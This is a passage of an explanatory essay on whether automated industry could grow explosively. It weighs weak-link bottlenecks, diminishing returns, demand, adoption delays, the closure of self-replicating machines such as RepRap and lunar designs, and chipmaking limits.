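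Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become far more useful at the end of 2027 and demand surges. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5–10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. American production of fighter planes saw similarly rapid growth during the Second World War, when it went from growing by 25% a year to almost tripling each year.

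These estimates assume that people manage and staff the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. Binder, who assumes AGI and includes robot labour, expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. The forecasts differ less about the early stage, since in both of them people would build most of the first few million robots. Denain and Rivière think robot labour would start to speed up production only after the first few waves of capable robots were at work. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom.

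## The case that bottlenecks would keep growth slow

Many economists expect AI to change the economy much more slowly than Binder expects, and they have good historical grounds for this. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an article by the economist Charles Jones, points out that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the trend. A desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet growth has stayed near 2%.

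Jones explains this with weak links, which are tasks that hold back the output of everything that depends on them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this idea.

### Weak links

Tasks are complements when more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A car factory with unlimited engines but a fixed supply of tyres can make only as many cars as it has tyres for. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 version of the idea after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

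Suppose a product takes 20 tasks in fixed proportions, and a factory has 100 workers, five on each task. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do each in unlimited amounts. If the other 95 workers go home, output stays the same, because five people still do the last task at the old rate. If all 95 move to the last task, output rises twentyfold. It can't rise further unless the factory finds more workers, the workers get better at the task, or a machine takes it over.

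Real tasks are a little more flexible. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as it gets easier to use more of one thing in place of another. As long as σ is below 1, every task remains essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if tasks that make up a share s of all costs become unlimited and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by

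(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In the example, s is 0.95. If the displaced workers also move to the last task, it has 20 times as many people, and output rises by another factor of 20.

| σ | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if all workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

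Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. Most studies of how easily equipment can replace workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the value for individual tasks must be lower than that. They also point out that the share of business income going to computers rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers now do far more. We would expect this if computing has become plentiful but can't replace the things that remain scarce. Similarly, uneven progress among suppliers holds back further innovation, according to research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute that uses data from 462 manufacturing industries.

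Binder replies that the workers freed from other tasks can do the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, so engineers would have a little over four years if output doubled every year.

This answer works if most people can learn the remaining task. A commenter on *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 essay about automated industry, objects that an airline pilot can't retrain as a paediatrician in a day. If only a tenth of the 95 displaced workers could learn the last task, 14.5 people would do it instead of five, and output would rise to 2.9 times its earlier level if the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. Much therefore depends on whether the last tasks are ones many people could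 learn, such as threading cables, or ones that take years of training.

The same issue affects a result about office work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive work, in unlimited amounts, and that this work accounts for a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 19%. But the formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved to manual work, doubled the manual workforce and were as productive as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%, or by 138% if the amount of equipment doubled too.

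### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, also use weak links to explain past growth. In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first but gains later because machines improve faster than people.

To measure this gain, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. According to these estimates, machines did about 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

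Combining these figures with official data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and equipment) up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, better machines add little to growth unless they also take over new tasks.

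The weakest part of the evidence is its reliance on estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If machines actually took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. An error of that size would invalidate the measurement of how much weak links mattered, but not the general idea of weak links.

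Jones and Tonetti assume in their main forecast that AI continues the historical pattern, in which automation helps people produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. In their January 2026 draft, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would be with steady growth. They warned that these numbers would change, and in the 29 March version the 2060 gain is 13% and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. Income in 2060 would be about 2.5 times its 2020 level, instead of 2.2 times with steady 2% growth. In Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the gain that seems to correspond to 2060 is 15%.

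The March version also has a much faster scenario, in which the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, and the result means only that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is lower than any of these. As Jones and Tonetti report it, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Binder objects that the low estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. Researchers at the leading AI companies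 have since largely stopped writing their own code, so that assumption no longer holds. Acemoglu's figure may be a fair estimate for the AI of 2023, but it doesn't cover a world where machines do all the work.

### When would machines be able to do everything?

Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the distant future. Machines might eventually do every task, they might never do the last 3%, or the human share might keep shrinking without reaching zero. In the main forecast, income follows almost the same path for about 75 years in all three cases. Slow automation is therefore enough to keep growth slow this century, even if machines eventually do every task.

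If machines keep taking over the remaining human tasks at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the human share of tasks will fall from 19% to 5% only around 2100. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, this would happen around 2055. These dates are somewhat late because the rate rises over time in Jones and Tonetti's model, but Binder's calculation starts at a point that the model's main forecast doesn't reach for generations.

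Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. The largest disagreement is therefore about how soon robots will be able to do general physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that this difference in timing explains nearly all of the difference between the forecasts. The blog's author expects such robots around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, but reads Jones's slow forecast as putting the robots in the 2040s or later. The author still expects weak links after 2030, but thinks they will be things like energy rather than human labour.

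The end of the decade looks early, given that robots in factory trials still overheat and can take months to learn a new skill. But the historical rate of automation may also be a poor guide. For most of the past century, engineers had to automate each task separately, whereas an AI that learns many tasks could take over large groups of them at once.

How much a bottleneck slows industrial growth also depends on the kind of task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include caring for a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Binder argues that an economy of factories doesn't need babysitters or singers to grow. Only the rewiring is clearly industrial work, and a company building a new factory could choose wiring that robots can install.

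Jones and Tonetti also hold investment at 20% of output, while Binder's fastest rate assumes that owners reinvest everything they can. These two assumptions would give very different growth rates even with identical robots.

### Could industry grow apart from the rest of the economy?

People often summarise the weak-link argument by saying that automating a share X of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − X). *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* argues that this treats the economy as a single production line, in which every part has to grow together. But if factories made ten times as much, doctors and lawyers wouldn't have to do ten times as much work. A group of industries can grow alone if it supplies nearly all its own inputs.

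The essay describes a core of automated mines and factories that would make machine tools, wire, sheet metal and motors, and buy chips and a few other components from outside. It cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for overcoming a bottleneck, because a shortage of workers could have stopped the growth of factories, but harvesting machines freed people from farm work.

A commenter replies that the economy is too tightly connected for this. Almost everything needs steel, concrete or copper wire, or depends on something that does. A self-contained core would have to produce nearly all such basic goods at competitive prices, so it would be at least as large as a big country's economy. It would then contain most kinds of industry, and the limit would apply inside it.

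The manufacturing engineer who wrote the essay accepts that the core would be very large, but thinks it would still be much smaller than the present economy, which mostly makes consumer goods. The engineer also agrees that the limit would hold until the core could make enough of its own inputs.

The author's economic argument is stronger than the commenter's. A large core can grow quickly if machines do all the work in it, and the commenter's limit applies inside the core only if some task there still needs people. Whether growth would be fast therefore depends on what the technology can do. The essay assumes AI that can design industrial machinery and keep it running reliably, but in January 2026 its author thought that language models couldn't yet design anything mechanical. Some ordinary jobs are also difficult to automate, such as fitting bundles of flexible wires. Carmakers avoid part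 of this problem by using rigid metal conductors, and refrigerator makers avoid handling foam sheets by producing the foam inside the cavity.

### Diminishing returns

Samuel Hammond raises different objections in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He was responding to forecasts of 30% annual growth, which would double the economy about every 2.6 years.

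Such forecasts often use a model in which output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of equipment, including AI workers. Growth can continue at the same rate only if α is exactly 1, so that doubling the equipment doubles output, a condition Hammond calls a knife edge. If α is even slightly below 1, each addition contributes less than the last, and growth eventually fades.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who made one of the forecasts, argue that α could be as low as 0.68 if new ideas contributed the other 0.32. Hammond doubts that research could keep contributing so much. Research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that there are barriers to putting ideas into practice.

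Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that automating research can offset these diminishing returns. Binder's answer is simpler, because his calculation needs no new ideas. Rich economies normally need ideas to grow because they can't manufacture workers, but an automated economy could.

This answers the objection about research, but α could still be below 1 if something else were in short supply. Once machines replace workers, the main inputs that nobody can manufacture are land and natural resources. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so α may be close to 1. If it were 0.95, output per machine would be 14% lower after a 20-fold increase in equipment and 29% lower after a thousandfold increase. This would slow growth only modestly over the first ten doublings, though it would matter a great deal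 in the long run. If α were 0.7, output per machine would fall by almost 60% after a 20-fold increase, and Hammond's objection would be much stronger.

Hammond also argues that rapid growth in one firm or industry may not lead to rapid growth in the whole economy. A pizzeria might get more efficient as it expands, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way to make pizza may not help with hamburgers. Some growth models reflect this by having researchers spread their effort over an expanding range of products. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that nearly all of these models absurdly imply that an economy could produce infinite output in almost no time by quickly reducing its range of products. The objection does little to weaken Binder's case, because he includes all industries together and doesn't assume that they get more efficient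 as they grow.

### Who would buy the output?

Hammond's objection about demand is harder to answer. Production has to serve somebody, and people can use only so much. The television host Jay Leno owns many cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, Hammond argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the industrial equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer version of Binder's argument, likewise suggests that the economy can't grow faster than people's desire for more things.

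Binder replies that people want far more than they have. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so if output doubled every year, it would meet this demand in three or four years.

Any further growth would need other buyers. Binder expects the countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. This is more convincing for countries than for companies, because a company that builds factories eventually needs customers, while a government that wants more drones than its neighbour may keep buying for as long as the neighbour does. Political rivalry could therefore drive automated industry to grow well beyond what consumers want.

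The dispute is partly about what to measure. Hammond is writing about GDP, while Binder measures physical output because he expects the prices of manufactured goods to collapse. Suppose physical goods make up a fifth of the economy and become unlimited, while everything else stays the same. Jones and Tonetti's formula then implies that GDP would rise by only 10% if σ is 0.3. People would spend most of their money on whatever was still scarce, including services they prefer to get from other people. Hammond notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earned about $17.50 an hour plus tips. GDP could therefore grow modestly even if the number of machines increased enormously.

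### How long adoption would take

New technologies usually take a long time to spread. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) noted that American factories didn't finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, about 70 years after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies affected economic statistics only years or decades after they appeared. Jones cites the slow progress of self-driving cars in the more than 20 years since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Jones also expects most of the gains to come late, because growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

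Binder thinks such delays would postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a delay of a few years makes little difference to the forecast. People have also adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Binder compares AGI to newly arrived skilled workers, who can start work without waiting for everyone else to learn a new technology.

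The comparison works better for software than for robots and power stations, which take time to build and which governments might restrict. A 20-year delay, closer to what happened with self-driving cars, would also matter much more than the few years Binder has in mind.

Binder predicts much faster growth than any on record. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* reports that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, doubling takes 5.6 and 5.2 years, so Binder's yearly doubling would be more than five times as fast. But both countries had to find people to staff their new factories and power stations, which a fully automated economy would not have to do.

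## How much of itself can a system make?

Even if machines did all the work in industry, growth would still depend on the supply of parts. A colony of fabricators that makes 98% of its own mass can't produce a working copy without the other 2%. Its growth therefore depends on how much of itself it can make (its closure) and on where it gets the rest.

### Four ways to count closure

The same machine can have high or low closure depending on what one counts. Feynman estimates that the Autofac's inputs are 92% steel by weight, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels, paint and all the electronics. These proportions are rough because he got them by scaling down the American economy. Each copy takes in 60 kg, which would be about 55 kg of steel, 3.6 kg of lubricant and cutting fluid, and 1.2 kg of other things.

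A colony that made its own steel and lubricant would reach 98% closure by mass. Feynman explains how the colony could get steel from rock, but not where the lubricant would come from. If it had to import lubricant too, closure would fall to 92%, and each copy would need almost 5 kg of imports instead of about 1 kg.

Closure is much lower when measured by value. If the steel and lubricant for one copy cost $70 and the other 1.2 kg, the imported "vitamins", costs $1,000, then imports are 2% of the weight but 93% of the cost. These prices are only illustrative, but Feynman agrees that the vitamins are worth far more per kilogram than the steel.

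Counting types of part shows how hard it is to close the remaining gap, because each machine that designers add lengthens the list of parts. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list stops growing only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If a design starts with P types of part, and each requires r new types, the total is

P + Pr + Pr² + … = P / (1 − r)

A design that starts with 1,000 types of part ends with 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the design never closes. Using the same few screws, bearings and motors everywhere keeps r low.

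Freitas and Zachary do a similar calculation for raw materials. For each chemical element, they work out how many kilograms of soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. If an element makes up 0.1% of the factory and 0.01% of the soil, and the plant recovers half of it, R is 20. The element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory has to dig. This is why the last few percent of closure took so much extra soil in NASA's lunar design.

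Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who designs self-reproducing machines for the Moon, says that a system must generate more energy than it uses. Feynman hadn't worked out how much electricity steelmaking would add to the Autofac's needs. Making steel with hydrogen takes roughly 3.5–4 kWh per kilogram if the ore is good. That comes to about 200 kWh per Autofac, less than a tenth of the 2,600 kWh that each copy already needs.

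### Growing on imported kits

Each Autofac needs an imported kit of roughly a kilogram, so a billion would need about a million tonnes of kits. The colony can't grow faster than the kits arrive. The table shows how long suppliers would take to deliver a billion kits.

| Kits per year at the start | Output stays constant | Output doubles every two years | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
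| 1 million | 1,000 years | 17 years | 9.4 years |
| 10 million | 100 years | 10 years | 6.1 years |
| 100 million | 10 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

A billion kits is a plausible number, since phone makers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, each with cameras, a processor and a battery. Delivering the kits fast enough would be harder. If the colony doubled every five weeks, it would need half of them in the last five weeks, a rate of about 5 billion a year. If the colony then stopped growing, demand would fall to almost nothing, so few suppliers would want to build factories to meet that peak.

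Designers of space industry face the same problem with higher freight costs. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a lunar factory with 80% closure, which means a fifth of each new factory's mass would have to come from Earth. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) suggests starting with simple equipment that can't reproduce and having each generation build a more advanced one. A plan on the space exploration website Centauri Dreams (2017) takes this approach to electronics. Local factories first make circuit boards and simple components, then large equipment such as chip-printing machines, and chips only in the next stage.

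A system can keep doubling without importing more each time if its closure improves quickly enough. Suppose a 100-ton system imports 20% of the mass of its first copy, and the imported share halves with each doubling. The first doubling takes 20 tons of imports. The second adds 200 tons of equipment and imports 10% of it, which is also 20 tons, and every later doubling takes the same amount. But after ten doublings, the system could import only 0.02% of the mass of its next copy, so it would have to make practically everything itself, including chips.

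### What RepRap printers made and imported

The best practical evidence about vitamins, the parts a self-copying machine can't make for itself, comes from RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that builds objects from melted plastic, including many of its own parts. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's first few years. Its founder, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath, deliberately avoided self-sufficiency and compared the printer to a flower that relies on bees. The printer makes accurate parts, people do the fiddly assembly, and in return they can use it to make other useful things.

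Bowyer chose printing over machining partly because a printer exerts little force and doesn't need a massive cast base. The RepRap team rejected printing methods that used lasers because a printer was unlikely ever to make a laser. In May 2008 a RepRap printed all but one of the plastic parts for a copy. After people assembled the copy, it printed the last part, a belt tensioner, for itself.

RepRap's closure by number of parts was 13%, the share that were printed plastic. Another 73% were nuts, bolts and washers, and 14% were other imports, such as motors, electronics and steel rods. Without the fasteners, closure was 48%. By mass, closure for the whole machine was roughly 15–20%, since the second version weighed 7 kg and contained about 1.1 litres of printed parts. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% on its website, and said that future versions would make their own circuitry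 but not their own chips.

Higher closure didn't always mean a better printer. The second version used ball bearings to make it more robust, but some owners replaced them with plain bearings, which raised closure from 48% to 57%. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) argues that trying to minimise imported parts made the printer weaker and harder to calibrate, and that the project should have used the cheapest and best parts, such as mass-produced aluminium bars. The criticism is a little unfair to Bowyer, who also thought that reproducers should depend on others, but choosing parts by price and quality is a sensible rule for a machine used near a hardware shop.

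The number of printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling about every three months. The count includes related printers that companies made by other methods, so not all of this growth came from self-reproduction. Printing one set of parts took only about 58 hours. The limits on growth were the time, money and interest of the people who bought the other parts and assembled the machines.

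### Tools, precision and upkeep

An Autofac would replace those people with a robot and make metal parts instead of plastic ones. It would then have to deal with problems that RepRap left to its suppliers.

**Alloys and cutting tools.** Machine shops now mostly cut steel with tungsten carbide, which the Autofac couldn't make. Feynman would go back to high-speed steel, which a shop can machine while it is soft and then harden with heat. When a tool wears down, the shop can soften it, sharpen it and harden it again. A commenter on his essay pointed out that high-speed steel also contains uncommon metals. It also cuts several times more slowly than carbide, so this substitution would raise closure but slow copying. Feynman thought he could manage with cast iron for the frames, one tool steel for most other things and a neodymium alloy for magnets, but he wasn't sure about the rest. Motors, for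 example, normally use thin sheets of a special steel with insulation between them.

**Precision.** The same commenters asked whether an Autofac could make a 0.8 mm drill bit as accurate as the one it started with. If errors grew by 5% in each generation, they would be more than four times as large after 30 generations. To prevent this, Feynman would use machinists' old methods for making precise tools with less precise ones. To make a flat plate, a machinist rubs two plates together with dye between them and scrapes off the high spots. Two plates might fit because one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, so the machinist adds a third. If every pair fits, all three must be flat. To make an accurate screw, a machinist can guide the cutting tool with a long nut, which touches many threads of an existing screw at once and averages out their errors.

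A colony wouldn't have to repeat all this for every machine. Jones and colleagues gave RepRap adjusting screws so that its owner could adjust each copy to match its parent's accuracy. The owner measured the parts with digital callipers, which the printer couldn't make. An Autofac colony could similarly import a few steel blocks of precisely known length and check its tools against them. The blocks would be vitamins, but they would be very light and the colony could reuse them.

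**Minimum plant size.** Some processes don't work well on a small scale. A small batch of molten steel, for example, loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, or almost 8 tonnes, which is enough for at least 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs if each needed material once a month. A colony of a few hundred would do better to import its steel, while a billion would need about 67,000 mills. NASA's lunar seed had a similar limit. According to Freitas and Zachary, the smallest practical unit of its chemical plant weighed about a ton, and the 100-ton seed needed two units of 1.25 tons each, so a much smaller seed would have needed a different process.

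**Jams and maintenance.** Machines also stop because of minor faults. In early RepRaps, the drive cable that pushed the plastic tended to break after about 50 hours, and a soft tube near the nozzle could swell and cause blockages. Later versions ran for several hundred hours with occasional adjustments. A commenter on Feynman's essay had worked for a company that spent over a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, though some needed frequent attention. If an Autofac stopped once every six hours, it would need help 140 times in the five weeks it took to make a copy. Its robot would have to deal with nearly all of these stops, including pulling tangled metal shavings out of the machines. Freitas and Merkle reported that some engineers thought factories would always need people for maintenance and troubleshooting. Those engineers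 were writing before robots could see and reason about what had gone wrong, so their view is weak evidence now.

Making each copy leaves about 10 kg of scrap and used lubricant, or 10 million tonnes for a billion machines. The steel mills could melt down the clean scrap, but oily shavings and spent cutting fluid would need a cleaning plant, which is not on Feynman's equipment list. Recycling the lubricant would also reduce one of the colony's larger imports.

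### Ellery's lunar machines

Ellery hopes to avoid most of these imports by designing machines that need fewer different materials, parts and manufacturing processes. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery argues that this is the only way to achieve closure.

The lunar system would be built mostly from iron, which hydrogen can extract from a common lunar mineral at about 900 °C. A few metals would do most jobs: pure iron for parts under tension, tool steel with 9–18% tungsten for cutting, silicon steel for motors, and an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt for wires. Carbon is scarce on the Moon, so Ellery would save plastic for uses such as insulating wires. Nickel, cobalt and tungsten are scarce too, and the machines would have to look for them where metal asteroids had struck. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes this asteroid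 material as the last material the scheme needs for full closure of materials.

Electric motors and vacuum tubes would perform nearly all the other functions. The motors would drive the rovers, pumps, lathes and 3D printers, and store energy in flywheels. Vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in early computers, would replace chips because they need only a few materials and no chip factory. Ellery told Space.com, in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, that making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible".

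In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), Ellery's group tried to print the first component, the motor. They printed the rotor from plastic filled with iron particles, used magnets that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had printed, and cut the coils from copper foil. They assembled the motor by hand, and it reached about 700 revolutions per minute but was too weak to be useful because of its coils. The foil strips had to be wide to avoid tearing, so only 17 turns fitted on each pole, compared with 95 turns of ordinary wire on an earlier rotor. Coils of conductive plastic were worse because they overheated.

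The group then built a motor with printed magnets and a printed rotor, but wound it with ordinary wire. It ran at 54% of the speed of the commercial motor it was modelled on. Most of the difficulty therefore came from printing the coils. A small winding machine like the Autofac's would avoid that difficulty. The magnets would be hard to make on the Moon, because they were 30% neodymium and lunar soil contains very little of it. Ellery's lunar design would use electromagnets instead, which need more wire and more power.

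Vacuum tubes are a more serious limitation. In Ellery's 2016 tests, a circuit that imitated two nerve cells steered a small robot around obstacles, and such circuits could also control motors. But the AI that would operate an Autofac runs on modern chips, which Ellery leaves out. A modern AI processor contains tens of billions of transistors, and ten billion vacuum tubes at one watt each would use 10 GW, far more than a large power station produces. Machines with tube electronics would have to work in very predictable surroundings or take instructions from computers elsewhere.

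### Is the existing economy a better replicator?

Ellery's vacuum tubes are an extreme case of a general trade-off. A simpler set of parts raises closure, but the parts often work less well. One of Feynman's critics argued that the whole industrial economy is already an Autofac, and a better one. Manufacturers use plastic housings because they cost less than steel ones, and carbide tools because they cut faster. Specialists have already compared the alternatives, so a design that rules out their choices should produce less from the same inputs.

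Feynman replied that he would accept some inefficiency to shorten the copying time, because a system that doubles faster soon produces more. He wasn't trying to make the cheapest, smallest or simplest system. But an Autofac still has to make things worth more than what it consumes, unlike much of Soviet industry, whose products were worth less than the resources they used.

The reply is right in principle. If the economy could double in a year and an Autofac in five weeks, the Autofac could be several times slower than planned and still win. But the comparison leaves out the factories that make the Autofac's kits. Suppose a kit costs $1,000 and its makers need $1.50 worth of plant for each dollar of yearly output. An Autofac that copies itself every five weeks uses 10.4 kits a year:

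10.4 × $1,000 × $1.50 = $15,600

Each 50 kg machine would then depend on $15,600 worth of plant elsewhere, and that plant would also have to double every five weeks. The Autofac seems to copy itself quickly partly because the equipment that takes longest to reproduce is outside the shed.

Simplification can still help if it removes the right things. Another commenter observed that an economy without pianos, piano factories or piano teachers could grow slightly faster, because none of them helps to make more machines. Carbide tools do help, so a system designed for growth should drop most consumer goods but keep the efficient tools. It would look more like a self-contained core of mines and factories than a one-metre shed. The commenter also thought Feynman should start with something bigger.

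The best level of closure also depends on freight costs. Ellery assumed in 2016 that sending a kilogram to the Moon would cost $2 million. At that price, delivering one Autofac kit would cost $2.4 million, so even a clumsy local substitute could be worthwhile. On Earth, shipping the kit might cost a few dollars, and it makes sense to buy nearly anything that another factory makes better. The important question there is whether those other factories can grow too.

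### Why chips are the hardest part

Chipmaking combines almost all the difficulties of closure. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes, according to Ellery. It needs extremely pure materials, very clean air and many specialised machines. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

A chipmaking machine is hard to reproduce mainly because it makes only chips, while the lenses, vacuum pumps and chemicals it needs all come from other industries. Its weight is a smaller problem. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a machine weighing several tons, making one chip a minute, would produce its own weight in chips in about 24 days, which is faster than an Autofac. A machine shop has a much easier start because a lathe can make many of the parts of another lathe.

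A self-reproducing system could use simpler chips for many jobs. Motor controllers don't need the latest circuits, and much older equipment can make them. One of Feynman's commenters suggested that low-resolution cameras would also work if the robot moved slowly and took several pictures of each scene.

The AI that directs the robots needs more advanced chips. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second and that a server with eight AI processors can do 30 times as many. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000. A robot working around the clock would therefore need

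$425,000 / 30 ≈ $14,000

of computing equipment, about half of it chips. This is less than the $30,000 that Binder assumes for the robot's body. But the plausible range for the brain estimate covers four orders of magnitude. If a robot needed ten times as much computing, that would cost $140,000, and chips would be a much larger part of the cost of a robot than its motors.

### Would chipmaking limit growth?

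People who expect very fast growth also disagree about chips. In the comments on the first part of Binder's series, one reader thought that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's equipment every year, though it probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a small share of all equipment, and that an economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip factories at once.

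The arithmetic supports Binder once fast growth is under way. If chip output doubles every year and a factory takes L years to build, the capacity under construction must be 2^L − 1 times the capacity already running. For a two-year build, that is three times as much. If working chip factories were 2% of all equipment, the unfinished ones would add another 6%, which is substantial but manageable.

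Binder's figures may understate how much equipment chipmaking needs. The model divides the American economy into 398 industries, but the equipment data cover only about 70 broader groups, so it gives each industry the average for its group. It therefore treats chip factories like the rest of the electronics industry, much of which needs far less machinery. If chip factories made up 6% of all equipment instead of 2%, and took two years to build, a doubling time of one year would rise to about 14 months. Growth would be noticeably slower but still extraordinarily fast.

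Getting started is harder, because chipmakers are not now building three times their existing capacity and couldn't start tomorrow. Their suppliers would have to expand first. The reader who raised the problem made a similar argument to Binder, doubting that money alone could quickly expand such a complicated industry. The limit might not appear until the fourth doubling, when the economy would need 16 times today's output. Binder was still sceptical, but hadn't studied chips in detail and accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

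Stockpiles and older chips might be enough for the first doublings, but not for many more. To keep doubling every year, an economy would have to start expanding its chip factories, and the firms that equip them, several years before it needed the chips.

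## How fast could today's production methods multiply themselves?

The estimate that a fully automated economy could double every year comes mainly from Binder, who based it on official records of what American industries buy from one another. Binder takes the network of mines, mills and factories as it was in 2017, assumes robots and AI replace the workers, and calculates how quickly the network could make more of itself.

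### From input-output tables to a growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. An input-output table lists what each industry buys to make a dollar's worth of its product. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to compile these tables.

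To get a growth rate from these tables, one also needs to know how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. Suppose that every industry grows at the same rate and that nobody consumes anything. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, B gives the capital (equipment and buildings) required, D the replacement of worn capital, and A the inputs used up. In words, industry uses up part of what it makes, replaces worn capital with another part, and adds the rest to its capacity. The solution in which every industry has a positive output gives the von Neumann growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

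An economy with two industries and no wear shows how this works.

| To make one unit a year | Machinery used up | Energy used up | Machinery needed as equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |

Suppose this economy makes 90 units of machinery a year. It needs 20 units of energy, 18 to make the machinery and 2 to make the energy itself. The two industries use up 9 + 2 = 11 units of machinery, which leaves 79 for expansion. Their existing equipment amounts to 90 × 0.5 + 20 × 2 = 85 units, so

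g = 79 / 85 ≈ 0.93 a year

The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.93, or about nine months. It is less than a year because new machinery immediately starts helping to make more.

If a unit of energy needed 4 units of equipment instead of 2, the total equipment would be 125 units, and g would fall to 79 / 125, or about 0.63. Doubling would then take 13 months. Energy is a small part of this economy's output, but it can slow growth because it needs so much equipment. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, g would fall by 0.1 in both cases.

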